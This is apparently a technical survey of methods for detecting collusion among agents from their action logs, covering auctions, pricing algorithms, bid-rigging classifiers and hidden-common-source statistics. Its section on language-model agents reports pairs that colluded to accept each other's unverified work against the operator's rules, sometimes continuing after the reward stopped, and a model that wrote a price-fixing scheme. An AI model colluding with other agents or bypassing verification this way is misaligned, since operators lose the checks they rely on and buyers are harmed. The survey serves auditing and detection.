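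He measured synergy between pairs, which is what two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next ones. He also tested whether the group's current error revealed more about its next error than the individual guesses did when their separate contributions were added up. He then calculated how much three agents' guesses revealed about the group's next error, and how much more this was than the best pair revealed. He compared all these measures with results from shuffled data.

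| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error predicts beyond the individual guesses | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Three agents add to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.026) | No | No |

The theory-of-mind groups were the most coordinated. Their guesses predicted the group's error mainly through information already present in pairs of agents, so more synergy does not explain the coordination. Agents in these groups were also the most likely to develop stable individual habits, such as guessing high. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better (p = 0.014), but neither predicted success by itself.

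The synergy results are fragile. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the group-error test at the 5% level, fewer than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, which an investigator with one log can't do. The result for pairs also depended on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed linear time trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy but the theory-of-mind groups didn't. When he used simulated agents that each searched alone as the baseline, which he considers the stricter test, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy.

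Groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger of two Llama models also showed signs of synergy, though not on every test. At most 14% of groups running on the smaller Llama model solved the task.

The agents in this experiment could influence one another only through the feedback. Given an agent's own earlier guesses and the full history of feedback, the other agents' guesses can't improve the prediction of its next guess. A Granger test that conditioned on all of this would therefore find no links, even in the best-coordinated group. Riedl's measures find dependence because they don't condition on the feedback.

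An auction investigator faces the same choice if the site publishes yesterday's winning price. If the investigator includes that price among the public variables, the test measures influence beyond what the site publishes. If the investigator leaves it out, the test can also detect agents that coordinate tacitly by reacting to the price, but it may flag competitors that are only following the market.

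## Deciding whether a dependent group is colluding

Honest agents often depend on one another. If six agents divide a list of software tickets, each should avoid the tickets the others have taken, so the log will show that their choices depend on one another. To call a dependent group collusive, an investigator usually also has to show that its members gain at someone else's expense, or that their actions make no sense for agents acting separately.

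### Who gains from whose decisions

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, look for the gain directly. Their collusion table records how each player's decisions change every other player's expected winnings. One way to fill it in is to estimate every player's expected winnings just before and just after each action. If C folds a strong hand and D's expected winnings rise from 2 chips to 6, that decision adds 4 to C's effect on D. Changes caused by the deal of the cards don't count, because no player chose them.

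The table below is invented. It gives the average effect in chips per hand, with the player who decides in the rows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −3 | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| D | −2 | −3 | +4 | +1 |

C's decisions are worth 5 chips a hand to D but only 1 to C itself, and D's decisions are worth 4 chips a hand to C. The two entries for each pair add up to +9 for C and D, and to between −5 and −2 for every other pair.

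Mazrooei and colleagues report that the method works in poker, and it doesn't assume any particular pattern of behaviour. It also avoids the difficulty Bonjour and colleagues' mutual-information test had with honest players, because a sensible fold after a raise barely changes anyone's expected winnings if the estimates already account for it.

The estimates are the weak point because they require the hidden cards and a good model of how the rest of the hand would go. A beginner who keeps misjudging one opponent can look like that opponent's helper. The gain may also be missing from the log. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, point out that bidding cartels can pay their losers with cash or subcontracts, and that it doesn't matter which firm wins if one person owns them all. A paid loser would look like a victim in the log, so a large one-way entry deserves attention as well.

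Villamil and Kertész designed a test for records that show only who bid and who won. For each ordered pair of firms (A, B) that met in at least three tenders, they count B's wins in those tenders and compare the count with a model in which every bidder in a tender is equally likely to win. If A and B met in six tenders with four bidders each, under this model B would win 1.5 of them on average, and would win five or more only about 0.5% of the time. For each pair that is still significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, they draw an arrow from the regular loser to the regular winner.

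Villamil and Kertész found 8,728 arrows between pairs of firms in 200,065 Philippine public works contracts from 2017 to 2025. Officials had referred three local offices for bid rigging, and two of those were among the twelve offices where pairs linked by an arrow appeared in the largest share of tenders in 2023–2025. This is encouraging, but a firm with lower costs than its neighbours will also receive arrows, because the model gives every firm the same chance of winning. Arrows appeared in 407 of 564 local markets, which may reflect differences between firms as much as rigging. Villamil and Kertész say that outcomes alone can't establish collusion.

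### Coalition regret and the effect of a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues measure gain among agents that are supposed to cooperate. They first split the system's total reward into a part r_i for each agent. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

δ_i = (highest r_i available to agent i) − (r_i it actually received)

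Coalition regret is the suspects' average regret. Coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus coalition regret. If two suspects could each have earned 2 more points and the other four agents could each have earned 5 more, the advantage is 3.

They used these measures to test what happens when two agents can talk privately. In the control runs, all agents shared one public channel. In the other runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no change to the task and no hint that they should collude. They ran ten matched pairs with each of 19 models, and another language model scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

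| | Average change with a private channel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score of the conversations | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The channel reliably increased talk that the judge rated as collusive, but it did not reliably increase the gain from that talk. The gain rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. In a follow-up with 50 pairs of runs, GPT-4.1-mini did gain (+2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30), but Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because its gain already stood out.

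The judge's scores may overstate how collusive the agents' messages are. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which is what the designer would want. On one of the judge's scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an increase of half a point may reflect ordinary planning. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

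The method assumes that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. With 20 agents, one of the 190 pairs will always have the largest advantage, even if nobody is colluding. It is safer to choose the suspects from the dependence graph in one part of the log and measure their advantage in another.

### Prices that no competitive seller would choose

Collusion usually requires each member to pass up a quick profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses this idea to design an audit of one seller's records.

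In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20 per unit. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither value exceeds its price. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If they collude at 0.60 and 0.66, they earn more in total, but each could earn still more by lowering its own price. When its rival charges 0.66, the low-cost seller earns about 0.171 per buyer at a price of 0.60 and would earn 0.177 at 0.52. The difference, 0.006, is its regret. An auditor would need roughly 10,000 buyers at each price before a gap that small would typically stand out from chance.

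The audit uses calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement f(p) for every price p that the seller used:

max over f of (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(f(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here T is the number of rounds and u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in round t. A seller passes if its calibrated regret is close to zero.

A weaker test would compare the seller's profit only with what the best single fixed price would have earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that this isn't enough. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet both would pass the weaker test.

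Logs record demand only at the price the seller charged. The audit estimates demand at other prices using the randomness in the seller's algorithm. If the algorithm charges 0.52 with a probability of 5%, each sale at that price counts 20 times, which makes the estimate correct on average. The 2024 audit required every price to have some chance of being charged in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement and accounts for untried prices by using the highest regret that the data allow.

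The auditor often doesn't know the seller's cost, so a seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in a plausible range. In the example, 0.60 would be the ideal price for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, so the low-cost seller could collude and still pass by looking like a competitive seller with a higher cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found in simulations that learning algorithms that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range was wide. Bajari and Ye's imaginary cartel, which multiplied every competitive bid by 1.1, would also benefit, because its bids are exactly what competitive firms would bid if their costs were 10% higher.

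A seller can also fail the audit without colluding, by pricing badly. Hartline and colleagues accept this because sellers can use known algorithms that pass, and lose little by doing so. A regulator could therefore require every seller to pass. The audit is more useful as a rule for sellers than as proof of a conspiracy. Auditing a single seller also doesn't identify its partners.

In 2022, Chassang and co-authors published screens that apply similar reasoning to procurement auctions. According to Hartline and colleagues, these screens use the bids of all firms and allow costs to vary between rounds. They test whether any beliefs that competitive firms could hold would justify the observed bids. A competitive firm here is one that responds to current conditions and does not, for example, punish a rival for an earlier low bid.

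An investigator may not need to know bidders' costs to find evidence of collusion. As a simplified example, suppose that in hundreds of sealed tenders, the second-lowest bid is always at least 3% above the lowest. Every winner could have asked for 2% more and still won. That would have increased its profit whatever its costs were, so an experienced competitor shouldn't keep bidding this way. A cartel might, because a clear gap ensures that the chosen firm wins. A poorly designed bidding agent could also forgo this profit, but it is less likely that every winner in a market would do so for years.

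### Classifiers trained on proven cartels

Another approach is to learn what collusion looks like from past cases. For *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) collected tenders from 13 markets in seven countries. Court rulings had confirmed collusion in all but one of the markets.

Their graph differs from a dependence graph, because its nodes are tenders rather than agents. Each tender starts with a list of statistics about the spread of its bids, and links connect tenders that have bidders in common. The network repeatedly updates each tender's description using its neighbours' descriptions, and then classifies the tender as collusive or competitive. A neighbour's influence depends on this score:

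score = (shared bidders / all bidders in either tender) × exp(−(time between them)² / λ)

Two tenders with four bidders each and three in common have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. The network learns λ, which sets how quickly the influence of older tenders fades. A softmax then turns the scores into weights. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, the most similar neighbour can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the least similar one. The result is therefore closer to a plain average than a reader might expect from the word "attention".

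The hardest test was to train the network on some markets and apply it to others.

| Markets | Average accuracy in markets not used for training |
|---|---|
| Eight, from Switzerland and Okinawa in Japan | 91% |
| Twelve, with Brazil, Finland and Sweden added | 84% |

The second result was 10 percentage points better than an older method that classified each tender separately. The network did poorly on tenders in the American milk market, where rigging had little effect on the spread of bids. It classified 94% to 99% of Californian highway tenders as competitive. Imhof and colleagues note that this agrees with Aryal and Gabrielli, but no court has ruled on those tenders, so nobody knows how many of the classifications are correct.

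Collusion is harder to detect when some bidders are outside the cartel. Imhof and colleagues report that an earlier classifier was 84% accurate when every bidder in a tender belonged to the cartel, but 61% to 77% accurate when only some did. A platform with 20 agents and two colluders would probably be closer to the second case.

Accuracy is also misleading when collusion is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tenders involve collusion and the classifier is right 84% of the time on both collusive and competitive tenders. It flags 42 collusive tenders and 152 competitive ones, so only 22% of its flags are correct. The training data also contain only detected cartels, so the classifier may miss schemes that leave a different pattern.

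### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without agreeing to. Much of the evidence comes from simulations of Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price and increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. As Hartline and colleagues summarise it, Calvano and co-authors (2020) found that such programs learned to raise prices above the competitive level and keep them there, although each was told only to maximise its own profit. Klein (2021) found a similar pattern of reward and punishment. Assad and co-authors (2020) found that prices at German petrol stations rose substantially in markets with two stations after both switched to pricing algorithms.

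Researchers dispute whether these programs learn to collude. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that the high prices could come from poor exploration, in which a program stops experimenting before it discovers that a lower price would be more profitable. Den Boer and co-authors (2022) reanalyzed Calvano and co-authors' simulations and concluded that the results didn't provide enough evidence that Q-learning systematically learns to collude.

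A regret audit can't distinguish collusion from poor exploration, because a seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation and one that never tried a lower price both miss out on profit. The rounds after a price cut are more informative. If rivals cut their own prices and then return to the high price, they are behaving as though they were punishing the seller that cut first. If they don't react, poor exploration is more likely. But programs that have settled on a price may never cut it, in which case the log contains no such rounds.

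In American law, neither explanation amounts to an illegal agreement. Hartline and colleagues cite a 1993 opinion in which the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". They also cite Judge Stephen Breyer, who considered such pricing undesirable but asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

Language-model sellers can fix prices openly. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, an experiment with models from mid-2025, a Grok 4 seller wrote a rotation scheme and told the other sellers what prices to ask. A separate model gave 75% of Grok 4's games an "illegality score" of at least 7 out of 10, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. Such an open scheme may not count as collusion under the definition in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), which requires cooperation that is secretive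 and harms another party.

### Three ways to break the same rule

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work. In each of a pair's ten episodes, both agents completed a task, exchanged messages and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could send only about 1,000, so the only permitted decision was to reject.

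The reward favoured breaking the rule. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same setup, explains that the pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work. If the partner's work is correct 87% of the time, accepting it earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. Most of the agents that followed the rule therefore received repeated feedback that their verdict was wrong.

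Across ten models, 94% of the pairs accepted each other's work without the log at least once. The Rzeczpospolita article *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują* describes three ways pairs came to do this and names a model typical of each.

| Route | Example | Share for that model |
|---|---|---|
| The agents openly agree to accept each other's work | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% |
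| One accepts and earns the reward, then the other follows | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% |
| Both decide to ignore the rule without discussing it | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% |

A log of the verdicts would often look the same for each of these routes, with both agents switching from "reject" to "accept" after a few episodes. If one agent switches first, the other may have imitated it, or may just have taken longer to reach the same conclusion.

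Unlike the members of a price cartel, each of these agents earns more points by accepting, regardless of what its partner decides, so none has to resist a temptation to cheat or punish others for cheating. A regret audit based on the points would pass the agents that broke the rule and fail the ones that followed it. An auditor of such agents would instead have to measure the harm to the operator, which relied on them to catch faulty work.

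The behaviour can also continue after the gain disappears. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents form a habit of accepting unverified work, then told them that the reward had stopped. The pairs still accepted unverified work in some episodes. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair and kept the reward off, the remaining agent continued, but the newcomer never joined in. Wiping the agents' memory ended the habit in every case.

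Whether each of these cases counts as collusion depends on the definition. In the table, "agreement" is based on the central idea of American competition law, although no court would treat unverified work as price fixing.

| Case | Agreement? | Communication followed by harm? (Rose and colleagues' first two conditions) | Gain at a victim's expense? (Foxabbott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers write a rotation scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes, if buyers count as victims |
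| Learning programs see each other's prices and keep them high | No | Yes, if the operator regards high prices as harmful | Yes, if buyers count as victims |
| Agents negotiate to accept unverified work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the operator counts as a victim |
| One agent imitates the other | No | Yes | Yes, if the operator counts as a victim |
| Both accept without discussing it | No | Yes, because they exchanged other messages | Yes, if the operator counts as a victim |
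| The pair continues after the reward stops | Only if it began with one | Yes | No, because the agents no longer gain |

Rose and colleagues' third condition, that the harmful action would have stopped without communication, might exclude the silent pairs. An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that some agents need very little from their partners to break the rule. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule and paired it with an untrained copy. The trained agent accepted unverified work in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained one did so in 69%, almost as often as when its partner was also untrained (72.5%).

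## How a hidden common source creates false links, and when it can be removed

A hidden common source can make agents appear linked even if they have never had any contact. Candés and Soltanolkotabi (2012), in *Discussion*, give the example of share prices that seem to depend on one another only because the companies all rely on the same energy source, whose price is missing from the data. When the actions are normally distributed, the false links it creates can be calculated exactly.

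### Twenty agents and one signal

Suppose each agent's action is a hidden signal s plus its own noise:

x_i = s + e_i

The signal and the noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1, and no agent responds to any other. Every action then has a variance of 2. Any two actions have a covariance of 1, because they share only the signal, so their correlation is 0.5.

If all 20 agents on the auction site share the signal, pairwise tests will link all 190 pairs. Conditioning on the other agents weakens these links but doesn't remove them. For any two agents, the average action of the other 18 is a good estimate of the signal, and knowing it reduces the signal's variance from 1 to 1/19. The two agents are left with a covariance of 1/19 and a variance of 1 + 1/19 each, so their partial correlation is

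(1/19) / (20/19) = 0.05

The partial correlation between each pair is small but not zero, so the dependence graph links every pair, although no agent responds to any other. A longer log makes more of these false links detectable. With 500 rounds, the Bonferroni threshold for a partial correlation is about 0.17, and only about one of the 190 pairs would cross it. With 5,300 rounds, the threshold is 0.05, and about half of the pairs would cross it.

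Suppose only C and D share the signal and the other 18 agents bid independently. Their bids contain no information about the signal, so the partial correlation between C and D stays at 0.5. It would typically cross the Bonferroni threshold after about 65 rounds.

| Agents sharing the signal | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

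### A sparse matrix minus a low-rank one

If the log had a column for the signal, the inverse covariance matrix would be sparse, because each agent would be linked only to the signal. Without that column, the inverse covariance matrix of the 20 agents is

K = S − L, where L = K_OH K_H⁻¹ K_HO

S is the agents' block of the full matrix and contains the links that remain once the signal is known. In this example, it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. K_OH is the column of entries that connect the agents to the signal, all −1 here, and K_HO is the same list written as a row. K_H is the signal's own entry. It equals 21, the sum of 1 for the signal's own variance and 1 for each of the 20 agents. Every cell of L is therefore (−1)(−1)/21, or 1/21.

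L has no zeros, but it is simple in another way. All its rows are multiples of a single row, which means that it has rank 1. With h hidden sources, its rank is at most h. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Convex Optimization*, use this difference to separate the two matrices. They minimise

−ln det(S − L) + tr[(S − L)Σₙ] + λ(γ Σ|s_ij| + tr L)

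where Σₙ is the covariance matrix computed from the log. S − L must be a valid inverse covariance matrix, and L can't have negative eigenvalues. The first two terms measure the fit, as in the graphical lasso, and the L1 penalty again favours a sparse S. The new term, tr L, is the sum of L's eigenvalues. Penalising it sets most of them to exactly zero, which keeps the rank low. The number γ sets the price of direct links relative to hidden sources.

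The analyst doesn't have to specify how many hidden sources there are, and the problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. But L describes only the sources' combined effect. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that infinitely many arrangements of hidden variables give the same L, so the analyst can't tell from L whether the source is a traffic bulletin or a shared language model.

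### Why a source shared by two agents stays hidden

With unlimited data and a very small λ, the fit determines S − L, and the penalties determine only how it is split between S and L. For the 20 agents, attributing all the dependence to one source gives a penalty of 20γ for S plus 20/21 for L. Attributing it all to direct links gives a penalty of about 37.1γ for S and zero for L. The one-source penalty is smaller whenever γ is above 1/18, and the estimator then correctly removes all 190 false links.

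If only C and D share the signal, their part of S adds 2γ to the penalty under either explanation, but the hidden source adds another 2/3 through L. The direct link therefore has the lower penalty whatever the value of γ. The estimator reports a direct link between two agents that have never had contact, and more rounds will not correct the error.

No other method could do better with this log. Suppose instead that D responds directly to C. C's action has a variance of 2, and D's action is half of C's plus noise with a variance of 1.5. Both variances are still 2 and the covariance is still 1. These numbers completely determine a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so every possible log is exactly as likely as it was with the hidden source. Frot, Jostins and McVean (2018), in *Graphical Model Selection for Gaussian Conditional Random Fields in the Presence of Latent Variables*, explain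 that a matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so it could belong to either the sparse part or the low-rank part.

A hidden source shared by only two agents is the worst case for detecting collusion, because a suspected ring is often just a pair. Two agents that run the same model, among 18 unrelated agents, might produce the same link as a colluding pair.

In the same example, a source shared by m agents incurs a smaller penalty than direct links only if γ exceeds 1/(m − 2). With γ at 0.45, the estimator removes a source shared by five or more agents but leaves the false links if only two to four share it.

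The estimator can also mistake direct links for a hidden source. Five agents that all respond directly to one another can have the same covariance matrix as five that share a signal. At the same γ, the estimator would delete all ten links among the agents that respond to one another. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that densely connected groups can cause this error, and a cartel of every bidder is such a group. An investigator should therefore examine L as well as S, since a large group's collusion may appear in L.

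### When the two parts can be separated

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure how concentrated each part is. The first quantity, ξ, is about √(r/p) at its smallest, for r sources spread evenly over p agents, and 1 when a source's effect is highly concentrated. The second, μ, is at most the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of S, counting the diagonal. If

μ × ξ < 1/2

then the split is unique, at least among nearby alternatives.

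In the worked example, S is diagonal, so μ is 1. The condition holds when 20 agents share the signal (ξ = 0.44) but fails when only two do (ξ = 1). A single real link among the 20 agents would raise μ to 2, and at least 63 agents would then have to share the signal for the condition to hold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimator may still work when fewer agents share the signal.

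For a finite log, the proof requires a still smaller product and a version of the incoherence condition from sparse regression. The number of rounds must exceed a constant times p/ξ⁴. Candès and Soltanolkotabi interpret this very roughly as d⁴p, where d is the largest number of neighbours, compared with d² ln p for methods that assume no hidden variables. For 20 agents with at most two neighbours each, these formulas give 320 and 12. Because the constants are unknown, neither figure can be used as a number of rounds, but the gap suggests that allowing for hidden sources could require many more rounds. Candès and Soltanolkotabi also asked whether the method would do nearly as well as the graphical lasso when there is no hidden source, which the theory did not show.

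### Simulations at the boundary

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the estimator on 36 recorded variables whose direct links formed either a ring or a grid. One to three hidden variables each affected a random 80% of the recorded variables. With enough samples, the estimator recovered the sign of every link and the correct number of hidden variables.

Frot and colleagues simulated 32 variables with 3,000 samples and made the hidden sources progressively narrower. Each variable depended on exactly one hidden source. The simulation also included 32 recorded inputs, which correspond to public information.

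| Hidden sources | Variables affected by each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Separating the two parts worked well |
| 8 | 4 | An intermediate case, in which a version that conditions on the inputs had an advantage when the inputs acted through a few broad patterns |
| 16 | 2 | "None of the methods performs well" |

Even these results are optimistic, because Frot and colleagues chose γ using the true graph, which an investigator doesn't have. Their own version of the estimator, which conditions on the recorded inputs and assumes nothing about their distribution, was less sensitive to the choice of γ. For the auction site, it would account for the traffic forecast and hidden sources in one step. However, it performed no better than the others when each hidden source affected only two variables.

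Chandrasekaran and colleagues analysed monthly share returns for 84 large American companies from 1990 to 2007. The ordinary sparse graph had 646 links. A model with five hidden variables had only 135, and it fitted the data better with fewer parameters. Allowing for hidden variables similarly thinned the graph of Senate votes.

Some of the strongest remaining links joined Baker Hughes to Schlumberger and to Halliburton. All three companies serve oil producers, so demand for drilling could easily be a hidden source that affects only a few of the 84 companies. The method can't determine whether such a link comes from a source like this or from one company directly influencing another.

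### Removing the largest component first

A simpler approach removes the leading principal component from the covariance matrix and then applies the graphical lasso to what remains. This component is the weighted combination of the agents' actions that varies most. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models with Latent Confounders* (Wang, Franks and Oh, 2021) shows that the approach works best when the hidden source is strong, widespread and unlike the agents' own main patterns of variation.

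For the 20 agents, the leading component is their average action. Removing it reduces the correlations between agents from 0.5 to about −0.05. Including a separate constant for each contract produced the same small negative correlation in Bajari and Ye's regressions.

If only C and D share the signal, the leading component is the average of their two actions. Removing it leaves each action's deviation from that average. These deviations are equal and opposite, so their correlation is −1. An investigator might mistake this correlation for evidence of a perfect bid-rotation scheme, although the adjustment created it.

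In simulations with 100 variables and 200 samples, Wang and colleagues found that this approach beat the alternatives when the source was strong and its pattern differed from the variables' own leading pattern. When the source was weak, removing it gave little improvement over the ordinary graphical lasso.

### Different information behind the same actions

A similar limit arises when agents choose their actions strategically. In *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games*, Miyashita (2026) asks what an outsider can learn about agents' private information from their equilibrium actions. In his model, all random variables are normally distributed, and each agent's best action is a linear function of its expectations about an unknown state, such as demand, and about the other agents' actions.

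Miyashita proves that any equilibrium in this model could also have arisen if each agent had received just one private signal of the form

signal = h_i × state + noise_i

where the noise can be correlated between agents. This holds even if the outsider knows every payoff and observes the full joint distribution of the state and the actions.

One of his examples is a market with many small firms. Each firm receives a private forecast of demand, and all of them receive the same shared forecast. Suppose that demand and every forecast error have a variance of 1, all means are zero, and there is no tax. Each firm's output is then

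¼ × private forecast + ⅛ × shared forecast

Once demand is known, any two firms' outputs have a correlation of 0.2, because both firms used the shared forecast.

Alternatively, suppose the firms have no shared forecast, and each has one private forecast with an error variance of 5/9. The errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the forecasters used some of the same data. Each firm now produces 3/8 of its forecast, and the joint distribution of demand and outputs is exactly the same as in the first market. Only in the first market did the firms have a common signal they could use to coordinate, but no one can tell from the log which market produced it.

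If the outsider assumes that each agent has only one private signal, they can recover each h_i and the correlations between the noise terms from actions at two different known states. They don't need to know the payoffs, but every agent's average action must differ between the two states. They can't test the assumption with the data, because every equilibrium is consistent with it.

Without that assumption, Miyashita obtains a lower bound on how much each agent knew. In the example, the bound is that a firm's information removes at least 64% of the variance in demand. The true figure is 67% in the first market and 64% in the second.

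An investigator with data from before and after a change in payoffs could tell whether the firms have a shared forecast or only private ones. Suppose the government introduces a tax that takes half of the price. If the firms have a shared forecast, the correlation between their outputs at a given level of demand rises from 0.2 to 0.31. The tax makes each firm less concerned about its rivals' output, so it has less reason to avoid acting on information that they also have. If the firms have only private forecasts, the correlation stays at 0.2, because each firm's output remains proportional to a single signal.

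This result assumes that the firms compete. A cartel could also change its behaviour after a tax, so a rise in the correlation would not by itself show that a shared forecast caused it.

### What proxies and varying inputs can recover

The most direct remedy is to record the source. If that is impossible, the analyst can use a proxy, which is a measurement related to the source. For C and D, suppose the proxy equals their signal plus independent noise with variance v. Their partial correlation given the proxy is

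v / (1 + 2v)

With v = 1, the correlation falls only from 0.5 to 0.33, and with v = 0.1 it falls to 0.08. In a log of 500 rounds, v must be below about 0.11 for the remaining correlation to fall under the 5% threshold for a single test.

Controlling for several imperfect proxies removes more of a false link than controlling for one. With k proxies that each have independent noise with a variance of 1, the partial correlation is 1/(k + 2). Eighteen proxies reduce it to 0.05, as the other 18 agents did when all 20 shared the signal. The analyst could therefore look for other agents that receive the suspected source, even if they bid on a different site. Copies of one measurement would not help in this way, because they have the same errors.

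Many rounds with varying public inputs can help if some inputs directly affect only one of the suspects, as in de Paula and colleagues' method. Suppose C publishes its advertising budget every morning, and the budget raises or lowers C's bid independently of the hidden signal. D's bid will move by half of each such change if D bids half of C's bid plus noise, but won't respond if the two only share the signal. If these changes have a variance of 1, a log of 500 mornings can estimate D's response with a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough to tell 0.5 from zero.

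A traffic forecast that reaches both agents can't be used to separate the explanations in this way, because both agents may adjust their bids to it directly. The budget test also requires that D doesn't react directly to C's published budget. Even a clear result of zero would not rule out collusion, because two colluders that follow a prearranged secret calendar also have a hidden common source, and neither needs to respond to the other's bids.

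## Agents built on the same language model

Two agents running the same language model may share a hidden source that no other agent shares, and separating a sparse matrix from a low-rank one can't remove such a source. An investigator who finds a link between C and D, then learns that both run on the same model, needs to know how strong a link the model alone would create. Researchers have reported correlations from about 0.05 to 0.9, depending on the task and the method of measurement.

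### Models that make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from questions with known answers. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

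Having the same developer affected agreement between models less than accuracy did. On Helm, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Brand names may be an unreliable way to tell which agents share a model. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

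Two independent models can give the same wrong answer if it is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the pairs that wrote most alike on unrelated prompts scored 0.17, and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.09. But the correction uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't account for hard questions that many models get wrong.

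Forecasts seem to be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between pairs of models' errors (forecast minus outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0) were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Some models may have seen the answers in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed most likely barely changed the average correlation.

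These correlations exaggerate what the models have in common, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two programs answered every question with an independent random number between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolved as yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random number a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the errors would be

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

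The models were much more accurate than random numbers, but two perfectly calibrated forecasters with the models' average accuracy would still have an error correlation of about 0.70 under the same assumption, even if their forecasts were independent given the outcome. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research, which may have used different questions or measures. It would be more informative to compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved as yes and questions that resolved as no.

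### Ten agents that count as 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with pairs of different models. The agents chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In separate runs of four small models, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

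A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of agents. Suppose each of N agents has errors with variance σ², and every pair of agents has an error correlation of r. Their average error then has a variance of

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

The average error of M independent agents would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives

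N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

For ten agents with r = 0.68, N_eff is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Adding copies barely helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.47. Begin and colleagues tested this in a simulated prediction market with 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B. N_eff stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

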